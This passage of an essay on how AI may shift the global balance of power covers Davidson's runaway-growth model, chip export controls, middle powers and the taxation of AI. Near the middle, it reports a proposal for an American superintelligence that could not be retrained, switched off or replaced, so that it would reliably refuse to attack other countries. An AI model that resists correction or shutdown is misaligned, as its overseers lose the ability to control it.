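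Daniel Drezner objects that governments cannot use the theory, because nobody knows in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding points to a method that looks for technologies mentioned in many classes of patent. Drezner also doubts that politicians will plan for gains that arrive decades later, especially when spreading a technology creates losers who resist it. Ding accepts that this needs more study. He suggests that it is difficult partly because the benefits of spreading a technology are thinly shared, while a subsidy to one industry creates a small group with a strong interest in defending it.

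### Britain's export bans

British governments acted as though power came from keeping inventions at home. From 1719 Parliament punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers. An act of 1750 raised the penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker recruited. That year Parliament also banned the export of tools for the wool and silk trades, and in 1774 it extended the ban to cotton and linen machinery.

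Enforcement was difficult because much of the technology was in people's heads. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 without drawings or models and rebuilt the spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was making wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Customs officers could not easily tell a mechanic from any other passenger, and smugglers shipped machines in pieces. The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825.

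The bans also divided British industry. Textile manufacturers wanted to deny machines to foreign competitors, but machine makers wanted to sell to them. As foreign workshops learned to build the machines themselves, the export ban deprived British engineers of orders without protecting the mills. Parliament legalised the emigration of artisans in 1824, began licensing some machinery exports in 1825 and ended the export ban in 1843.

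Britain's lead nevertheless grew for some time after its industrial secrets had reached other countries. On Bairoch's index, French manufacturing per head fell from 48% of the British level in 1830 to 31% in 1860, and German manufacturing from 36% to 23%. Belgium did better, reaching 44% in 1860. Germany then rose to 74% by 1913. Other countries needed more than access to British machines to catch up, and some took decades to acquire what else they needed.

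### How Japan learned to copy

Countries trying to industrialise needed, among other things, technical knowledge in a language their people could read. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024), by Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein, found that most of the world's technical books in the nineteenth century were in English, French, German or Italian. A Japanese engineer who wanted to build a steam engine in 1860 had no manual to follow, and Japanese lacked words for many of the parts.

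After taking power in 1868, Japan's new government paid for dictionaries and translations of technical works on a scale that no other non-Western country attempted. By the late 1880s, Japanese readers had about as many technical books as German readers had in 1870.

Juhász and colleagues then used the text of British patents to estimate which industries stood to gain most from the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. If written knowledge mattered, those industries should have grown faster than others only where people could read about the technologies. They did grow faster in countries and colonies with access to technical books, and not elsewhere. In Japan, they did so only after the translations. This timing is good evidence that written knowledge mattered, because Japan had opened its ports to Western trade in the 1850s and could already import the machines.

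Books were useful only to people who could apply them. The Japanese government was also opening schools, hiring foreign engineers to teach in a new engineering college and building model factories, such as the silk mill at Tomioka in 1872. This all happened within about twenty years, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of translation from that of training. It does show that lifting an export ban is not enough to spread a technology.

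Japan's military power grew long before its share of world output did. Japan produced 2.4% of the world's manufactured goods in both 1880 and 1900, while China still produced 6.2% in 1900. Yet Japan defeated China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05. Beckley's formula does not predict the first victory. With Maddison's figures, it rates China about a third more powerful than Japan even in 1913. Japan's government had raised a modern army, taxed its farmers heavily and bought many of its best warships from Britain, which half a century earlier had required a licence to export spinning machines.

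## Whether the leading AI state could pull away from the rest

Industrial latecomers have caught up partly by copying the leaders, as Japan did after 1868. Tom Davidson's August 2025 essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether AI could end this pattern, with the country that leads in AI eventually producing more than 99% of the world's output by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

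### How a small lead could widen

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work would break this rule, because output could then buy more machine labour and growth would speed up as an economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with a formula:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant, the same for every country. The growth rate equals *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

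Suppose the leader starts 1.25 times as large as its rival and initially grows at 2% a year (*kY*₀ = 0.02). The rival then initially grows at 1.6% a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio | Leader's annual growth rate | Rival's annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 2.08 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 6.25 | 2.78 | 2.25 | 10% | 4.4% |
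| 49 | 62.5 | 4.63 | 13.5 | 100% | 7.4% |

The lead barely grows for 20 years and widens mostly near the end. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it must stop being accurate before then. Davidson calculates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything, and thinks much faster doubling may be physically possible.

There is little historical evidence that larger economies grow faster. China's economy was far larger than Britain's in 1820, but it then fell behind. Davidson's formula is meant for a period when machines can replace workers completely, so the nineteenth century does not refute it. But this also means that the argument depends on theory rather than on any country's past growth.

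### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade share much of the benefit of one another's growth, so the relevant size may be that of a trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. The leader would therefore need more than half of world output before it could pull away alone.

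Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point through its lead in AI, and estimates that its share of world output would rise to about 70% if it grew as much as Britain's did. That estimate uses Britain's eightfold rise over four centuries, but a tripling is a fairer guide to what industrialisation did. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to 50%, exactly the threshold. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

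No country is self-sufficient, however. American firms could not make advanced chips without ASML and TSMC. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and a government might accept that delay to gain dominance. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

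Davidson's example assumes that everyone loses equally. Suppose instead that the United States produces 60% of world output and that withdrawing from trade cuts its output by two-thirds, while the other countries keep ASML and TSMC and lose only a third of theirs. The American share would fall to about 43%, and the rest of the world would be the larger bloc. Separation would therefore benefit the leader only if it could replace its suppliers more easily than they could replace it.

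### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader. Countries behind the frontier can adopt discoveries that the leader had to make, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI has been easy to copy so far. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used per answer. Foreign engineers could also take apart any robot or chip they managed to buy.

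American companies would have good reason to spread the technology themselves. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so an AI company could earn more by selling its services abroad. Davidson imagines AI systems in American data centres telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent the technology from spreading this way, the American government would have to block profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer for a time. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if a group of allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

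Copying might be too slow to keep rivals from falling behind. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as 50 ordinary years. If a rival's engineer needed six months to understand the leader's latest robot, it would be obsolete by then. Spies would also have fewer people to recruit if AI systems did most of the secret work.

That reply assumes the followers have no comparable AI. If German firms could rent American systems, or use slightly worse Chinese ones, they could copy faster too. Suppliers with no close competitor would also have bargaining power. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the leader's profits, or wait and work with whichever developer was second. The argument for a runaway lead therefore depends heavily on whether one country can deny others access to good AI.

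Davidson gives less weight to the fear that forming a bloc would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally wealthy people formed a bloc to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, so people might refuse to join the first bloc. But a shared ideology or a binding agreement could hold a group of countries together, and a national government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

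Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying, which it might not make. That country could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

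Davidson also thinks one company is unlikely to outgrow the world. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of robots and factories, and doubled them every month, would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled only once a year, which is closer to Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI matches people, the company would have about $1.7 trillion by then.

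### Why poor countries could fall further behind

Poor countries could fall further behind rich ones even if nobody tried to hold them back. *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (Cristian Alonso and colleagues, 2022) models how a sudden improvement in robots that can replace workers would affect a rich region and a poor one.

The gap widens partly because robots save more money where wages are high. Robert Allen explained Britain's early mechanisation in the same way. In Alonso and colleagues' model, the higher returns in the rich region then draw investment away from the poor one, whose output can fall for a time. If robots mainly replace unskilled workers, the poor region's exports also become cheaper, so it can buy less from abroad.

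The result depends on which workers AI replaces. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the model's estimates of the long-run gain in American output range from 4.7% to 19.5%. The divergence and the largest American gains occur when AI replaces mostly unskilled labour. Today's AI does far more office work than manual work, so that case is less certain. A chatbot that gives competent medical or legal advice could also be most valuable where doctors and lawyers are scarce.

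Developing countries have some reason to hope for rapid AI adoption, since many went straight to mobile phones without building a full landline network. Middle-income countries accounted for about half of the world's generative AI use in 2024, but low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because many people there have no electricity. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment writes that African developers choose between American and Chinese models largely by what they can afford and access, so cheap open-weight models may help them more than a small improvement in the most advanced models.

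### How the United States, China and Europe compare

The American lead is largest in computing power. The Council estimated that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, with China second, although the underlying data covered only 10 to 20% of the total. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts Europe's share at about 5%. Chinese developers trained almost all their models on American hardware.

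Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only about $9 billion into Chinese AI. *AI's Economic Winners* (Patterson, 2026) points out that this comparison understates Chinese spending because the state finances much of the country's technology. The Council cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI for 2025. Even so, the roughly $740 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 is far larger. The EU attracted about $50 billion of private AI investment from 2013 to 2024, compared with more than $470 billion in the United States.

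Patterson reports that Chinese organisations employ more of the world's top AI researchers than American ones do, about 37% against 32%. If the trend of the past ten years continues, China's lead could reach two to one by 2028. China also received nearly 70% of AI patents in 2024–25, but patent counts are a poor measure of quality, and some of the researchers behind the best American models publish less than they used to.

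China also has an advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, where data centres are expected to use 7 to 12% of the supply by 2028, up from 4% in 2023. Chinese firms also dominate the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need, including gallium. The Council cites a forecast that data centres alone could require more than a tenth of today's world gallium supply by 2030.

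Neither the United States nor China has a large lead in the models themselves. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American one in December 2026. Negele and colleagues put European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. AI use is spread even more widely. Only 19% of visits to ChatGPT came from the United States in late 2025, and people in Israel and Singapore used Claude most per head. If Jeffrey Ding is right that power comes from spreading a technology through the economy, these usage figures matter more than the ranking of models.

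On this evidence, the United States has an advantage in money and chips, and China has one in electricity and possibly talent. Neither country is close to producing half of the world's output.

### Chip controls as a test of blocking copies

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. These controls are a better test of Davidson's argument than Britain's old export bans, because no emigrant could rebuild an ASML machine from memory. The American rules also cover some equipment that foreign companies make using American technology.

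Chinese developers could still use advanced chips they could not import by renting them in other countries. A company in Beijing can train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

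The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The effect on its position can be estimated roughly:

average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot released a model every six months, its best model would be five months behind on average, rising to eight months with yearly releases. The lag on release day might also grow, since the company would have less computing power for experiments. Such a delay would hurt Moonshot commercially, but it is far smaller than Britain's lead over most of Europe in 1850.

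Some chips also reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips, so it is hard to judge how much the restrictions have reduced China's supply.

Chip controls also do nothing to stop distillation, which AI companies and the US government are trying to limit by other means. A government could restrict access to the models themselves, but this can cut off its own citizens too. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes how the US government directed Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone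 until the government lifted the controls. In 2025, the US government had also required a licence for sales to China of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip, and then reversed itself. Both reversals support Davidson's doubt that a government would keep blocking its own companies' sales for long.

Four years of controls have not stopped Chinese developers from staying within months of the frontier. The controls may still have had some effect, because those developers might have drawn level without them, and Moonshot evidently expects the new rule to hurt it. The evidence so far suggests that a determined government can slow the copying of AI, with some harm to itself, but gives little reason to think that a government can stop it.

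### The cost of staying ahead

A lead may also be too expensive to keep. The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of the Oxford Internet Institute and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. They describe the United States and China as two "AI empires" that can make other countries dependent by controlling models, chips, energy and capital. 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) includes a Chinese translation of much of the essay.

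Ferguson and colleagues compare this control with Britain's in the nineteenth century. They argue that Britain's dominance rested mainly on its control of routes and services the world economy needed, such as coaling stations, the Suez Canal, undersea telegraph cables and London's banks. A government or company that builds its services on a foreign AI model faces a similar risk, because the model's owner could raise the price or cut off access overnight.

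They expect the main danger to each empire to come from its own budget. They argue that a great power can manage only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of the Royal Navy's battle fleet obsolete and erased most of Britain's lead over Germany. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. In 2024 the United States already spent more on interest (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion).

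The *Dreadnought* is a useful warning that a breakthrough can destroy its owner's existing advantage, but the budget argument fits AI less well. Private companies pay for most American data centres, so their spending does not compete directly with pensions in the federal budget, though it competes for electricity, engineers and savings. The economist Andrew Watt objects that Ferguson and colleagues confuse a shortage of real resources with a shortage of money. Watt considers debt a problem to manage rather than a crushing burden for a state that borrows in its own currency. Watt adds that China's push towards electrification may be a fundamental advantage over the United States, and that the essay barely mentions Europe.

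### How rivals might respond with force

Davidson deliberately leaves out military action, which could end an economic lead before it became decisive. Negele and colleagues review how this might happen if AI came to match people at most mental work. Automated research could bring new weapons before an enemy had time to adapt, though Negele and colleagues note that such "wonderweapons" have been rare. AI could also make planning, logistics and arms production more efficient. Some writers compare the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a technologically advanced coalition quickly defeated Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world. Others reply that poor training, command and morale did much to decide that war.

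A state that expected to fall permanently behind would have a strong reason to act early. It could hack a rival's data centres, damage its models or, in the extreme case, start a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from seeking dominance through AI, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Critics fear that the policy would encourage escalation, and doubt that sabotage would work reliably. A model's weights fit on a few disks, so destroying one data centre might achieve little if copies existed elsewhere.

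Taiwan could be a cause of war for the same reason. Ferguson and colleagues think TSMC is still irreplaceable and the danger of a conflict over the island has not passed. They suggest limiting models that can carry out cyberattacks or design biological agents, but concede that checking compliance would be difficult. In the June 2026 working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson found little sign of an arms control agreement on AI and wrote that only financial and physical limits constrained the race.

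### Countries without frontier models

Most rich democracies have capable governments and industries but no frontier model. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) call these countries middle powers and argue that they should compete in using AI well, since they were never going to win the race to build it. In their summary for the Foundation for American Innovation, they ask which contracts could guarantee lasting access to foreign models and which bottleneck in the AI economy each country could occupy. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate investment in one or two specialities and trade these for long-term access.

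This advice fits Ding's theory, but it is risky if access arrives late. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* imagines that American firms and agencies always get new models two months before anyone else. With a model that finds security flaws, they could repair their own software while foreign companies remained exposed. As models became useful for research and production, the advantages from each head start could accumulate. This concern assumes that the newest model is much more useful than one a few months older, which is not true for most tasks today.

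Anton Leicht told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that countries should ask what would stay scarce if intelligence became abundant. Machine tools, minerals and skilled manual work are plausible answers. But the United States would still have more bargaining power than the countries that supply these, and it would have a reason to build up its own industry so that it no longer needed those countries.

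*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* (Davidson, 2026) recommends a harder line. The United States needs Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese firms to stay ahead of China, so these countries should demand access to AI on the same terms as American companies, and be willing to turn to China if they do not get it. If they succeed, competition among AI companies could leave much of the profit with the owners of factories, brands and local knowledge, most of whom are outside the United States.

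As a fallback, Davidson proposes that middle powers press for American superintelligence that would refuse to attack them. This refusal would be reliable only if the US government could not retrain, switch off or replace the system. Davidson admits that Americans might regard such a permanent transfer of power to AI as insane. The threat to side with China also has a weakness, because carrying it out would replace dependence on one superpower with dependence on another, and most of these countries rely on the United States for their defence.

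Europe has more bargaining power than its small share of computing power suggests, mainly because of ASML. But Negele and colleagues consider this bargaining power to be of limited use, and warn that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic decline. They found that EU policies had become more ambitious but had not kept pace with the competition. Their main recommendation is that the European Commission order a report on preparing for human-level AI, a modest response to such a large risk. They defend this recommendation by citing the example of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

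### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and only about 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so most held a definite view.

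The split is partly by age. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% forecast concentration, compared with only 32% of those aged 65 or over. Older people made up a large part of the sample, but weighting the three main age groups equally would raise the overall figure for concentration only from 46% to about 49%.

The sample has other limits. Of the roughly 230 people who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and under 1% in each of Africa, South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. The countries most likely to depend on foreign AI were therefore barely represented. Only 39% of respondents rated themselves as familiar with technical developments in AI, compared with 73% for international relations. The disagreement may also reflect an open technical question, which is whether models will keep improving predictably as developers use more data and computing power.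 Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that AI's influence on geopolitics will depend on the answer.

More than 60% of respondents thought that nationalising a leading AI company would concentrate the ability to build frontier models, and 53% said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65% thought that a major open-weight release would spread that ability. Slightly more than half expected the economic gains from using these models to go to a few people in the most developed economies. They also expected office work such as information technology and back-office services, which India and the Philippines have relied on to catch up with richer countries, to suffer most.

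## Whether governments would keep their power over companies and revenue

Comparisons between the United States and China usually count a country's AI companies as part of its power. This makes sense only if the government can tax those companies and make them obey the law. A government also needs workers and soldiers who cooperate, and AI could make both less necessary.

### How Britain learned to tax

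The British government could tax and borrow heavily before the country had many factories. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer traced this ability to the wars with France that began in 1689. Parliament paid for them increasingly through the excise, a tax on goods made in Britain such as beer, soap and candles. The number of excise officers rose from about 1,200 in 1690 to about 4,900 in 1783. They measured brewers' vats and inspected their books, and the steady revenue reassured the government's lenders.

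Taxes on ordinary wages came much later. When Parliament revived the income tax in 1842, it exempted incomes below £150 a year, which left out nearly all workers. The United States began taxing most workers' incomes only during the Second World War, when the number of people who owed federal income tax rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million. Governments have managed without large taxes on wages before, although they spent much less then.

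### How workers gained political power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that nineteenth-century elites widened the vote to prevent revolution. Promising better treatment would not have been enough, because the elites could break the promise once the danger had passed. Suppose workers can threaten a revolt in only one year out of five, and the rich can give them at most 20 units in such a year. Workers then expect an average of 4 units a year. If they would revolt over any average below 10, only a lasting change such as the vote can satisfy them.

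Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a different explanation. Growing cities needed sewers and clean water, and many members of the elite preferred politicians who competed to provide such services over those who handed out favours. Party rivalry also mattered. The Conservatives helped defeat a modest Liberal reform in 1866, then passed a broader one the next year that roughly doubled the electorate.

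Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the revolution theory on the Reform Act of 1832. They found that constituencies near the Swing riots of 1830–31, in which farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work, were more likely to elect supporters of reform. So people can influence politics even when employers need them less, though the act did not give these labourers the vote.

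Workers in essential industries could also pressure a government by striking. Nearly a million British coal miners went on strike in 1912, and Parliament passed a minimum wage law for the mines within about five weeks. Soldiers have sometimes had even more influence. In March 1917, troops in Petrograd mutinied and joined the crowds they had orders to suppress, and the tsar abdicated three days later.

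AI that could run mines and power stations would make strikes less effective, and a government with autonomous weapons would depend less on its soldiers' consent. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right about how people won the vote, people would lose much of the leverage that secured it. But parties would still compete for votes as long as elections continued.

### The company that governed Bengal

The English East India Company shows how long a government can take to control a powerful firm. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The company kept collecting taxes there during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. By the early nineteenth century, it had an army of about 200,000 men.

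The British government gained control of the company when it ran short of money. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million and began to regulate its rule in India. An act of 1784 put the company's political and military decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament used the 20-year renewals of the company's charter to end its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trading business in 1833. After a large rebellion in India in 1857, the British government took over the company's territory and army. By then the company had been taxing Bengal for 93 years.

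The company had shareholders and former employees in Parliament, which helped it resist. But it depended on the British navy and on a charter that Parliament could change, so ministers never lost the means to control it.

### Whether labour is losing its share of income

The argument that AI will weaken people's hold on their governments has three premises: AI reduces the share of income that goes to labour, the smaller labour share shrinks the tax base, and a government that needs less from its people does less for them.

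Labour's share of national income is already falling in the United States. Employees received 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and the country was on course for its first year below half since records began in 1929. A separate official measure fell to 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since 1947, GDN Online reported. But the share has been falling for decades, partly because of weaker unions and competition from abroad, so these figures are little evidence of AI's effect. A falling share also doesn't mean that workers earn less, since profits can grow faster than pay.

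The history of the Industrial Revolution is somewhat reassuring. Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, however, wages grew faster than output per worker. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that workers who lose their jobs to AI are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. That argument is reasonable as long as some work remains that people do better or more cheaply than machines, but it doesn't cover the case in which AI can take over any new jobs too.

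### What would happen to tax revenue

The United States relies heavily on taxing work. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in 84% of federal revenue in 2024, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026). That figure overstates the dependence on wages, because individual income tax also covers investment and business income. Allowing for this, *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts labour's share at about three-quarters.

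Income from capital is usually taxed less than income from labour. The top US federal rate is 37% on labour income and 21% on corporate profits, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Shareholders may owe further tax on their gains, but they can delay or avoid much of it. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate a 15% tax rate on income from AI capital. They assume a rate of about 10% on new investments that just cover the cost of funding them, and 28% on existing assets and unusually high profits. An equal mix gives 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for evasion.

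Suppose, then, that wages pay 30% and capital pays 15%:

| Case | Output | Wages | Capital income | Tax revenue | Revenue as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24.0 | 24% |
| Wages fall to 40% of output | 100 | 40 | 60 | 21.0 | 21% |
| The same, with output 20% higher | 120 | 48 | 72 | 25.2 | 21% |
| Wages fall to 10%, with output 20% higher | 120 | 12 | 108 | 19.8 | 16.5% |

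Growth can make up for the revenue lost to a moderate shift of income from wages to capital, but a nearly complete shift would require much more growth or higher taxes on capital. To bring revenue back to 24% of output, the government would have to raise the tax rate on capital income to 20% if wages were 40% of output, and to about 23% if they were 10%.

Published projections mostly resemble the moderate case. Economists at the Yale Budget Lab expect rapid AI growth to add as much as $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour kept its present share of income. Dynan and colleagues modelled a scenario in which productivity growth rises by one percentage point a year and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal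 debt after 30 years would still be lower than otherwise by the equivalent of 49% of annual output. If well-paid workers shared the gains, the reduction would be 94%, because the government would collect more tax from them.

Those debt figures are too optimistic about the government's finances, because they assume that much public spending grows more slowly than the economy. In the simplest scenario that Dynan and colleagues studied, debt falls by 39 percentage points relative to output. Slower spending growth accounts for 30 of those points, and higher revenue for only two. A government facing mass unemployment would be under pressure to spend more. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

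Competition among AI companies could also reduce tax revenue. If a few firms control AI, they earn large profits that a government can tax, although Price and Suresh find that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour. If anyone can use AI at cost, prices and profits fall. The public gains from cheaper goods, but the government can collect fewer dollars in tax while its debts stay the same.

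### Taxing an economy that needs few workers

Governments could not solve the problem just by raising taxes on the remaining wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a limit on what a labour tax can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = *s* / (1 + ε*s*)

Here *s* is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the most a government can raise from labour taxes is 46% of output when labour earns 60% of income, but only 9.5% when labour earns 10%. American taxes of all kinds take about 25% of output. Labour taxes alone could raise that much until *s* fell to about 29%, at which point the tax rate would have to be nearly 88%.

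Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend moving towards taxes on consumption. They calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace all American taxes. Someone who lives off shares pays no tax on wages but would pay this tax when spending the money. If the rate stays constant, the tax has the same effect as a tax of about 27% on all wages and existing wealth, and it does not discourage saving. But it collects nothing from billionaires who keep their wealth invested, even if they use it to gain political influence.

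AI systems that ran companies on their own and reinvested almost everything would leave few wages and little human consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing the systems' capital directly in that case. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. The calculation assumes that a government could still collect the tax from such companies.

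Until then, Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing computing power, which they compare to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Britain industrialised while taxing glass until 1845, bricks until 1850 and paper until 1861, so the comparison is a weaker argument against the tax than it seems. Korinek was an unpaid adviser to Anthropic when the article appeared. The company would benefit if governments followed this advice, but it had no say in the work.

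Other countries may find it harder to tax AI. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* warns that countries without a leading AI company could lose corporate tax revenue. They could still tax what their own residents buy, including AI services from abroad. Governments could also own shares in AI companies. Dynan and colleagues point out that politicians can cut a tax with a narrow majority but would find it harder to give up shares the public already owns.

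### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a government that got most of its revenue from AI would neglect its people, as many governments funded by oil do. Most governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because educated, productive citizens pay more tax, but an oil state gains little revenue from a better school. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this incentive even more than oil does, because AI could also replace people in the army and civil service and would not run out.

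But some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to fear of revolt, which pushed some rulers to share the money. But Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that fear.

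Researchers have long disputed whether oil weakens democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of research that links oil to autocracy, weak institutions and civil conflict. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, instead of comparing oil states with others, and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm to democracy began in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry from foreign companies and kept much more of the profit.

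A country's existing institutions seem to affect whether new wealth weakens its democracy. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it discovered oil and has saved over $1.7 trillion in a public fund. Many of the countries that lead in AI or use it heavily are democracies too. But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, so its government still depends on taxpayers. Its example is weak evidence about what would happen in a democracy whose government didn't need their money.

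Retired people are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare. They have this political protection partly because people believe they earned these benefits by working, and that belief would not apply to people who had never had a job.

Andersen and Ross found that the danger was greatest where the state itself collected the oil profits. AI may differ because private companies own most of it. A government would first have to get its share from those companies, which, unlike the owner of an oil field, would have to keep spending on research to stay ahead of competitors.

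### Whether today's owners would keep control

The people who own most capital now may not own it after a period of rapid growth. English landowners kept their estates but lost their economic lead to businessmen. Suppose that every time total wealth doubles, the holdings of existing owners grow by only 90%, because newcomers capture some of the gain. The existing owners' share of wealth shrinks by 5% with each doubling, and after ten it is about 60% of its starting level. That would take about 234 years if wealth grew by 3% a year, but about 26 years at 30%. The newcomers could be founders of new companies or, if the law allowed it, AI systems themselves.

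Today's investors are better placed than the landowners were, because they can sell shares in seconds, while family settlements made many estates difficult to sell. Large companies can also buy stakes in their challengers. Korinek and Vipra report that Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by November 2024, which gave its shareholders an indirect stake in a company that few of them could have invested in themselves. A change of owners matters less to a government than whether it can tax the new owners.

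### AI companies and governments

Companies have overtaken governments in AI research spending. Segal reports that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, about 3% of what private investors put into American AI in 2024. The comparison is rough, because much of the private money pays for ordinary business costs, but the gap is enormous. Officials therefore depend on the companies to explain what new models can do. The companies also have unusual access to political leaders. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman stood beside President Trump at the White House as Trump announced a data-centre project of up to $500 billion.

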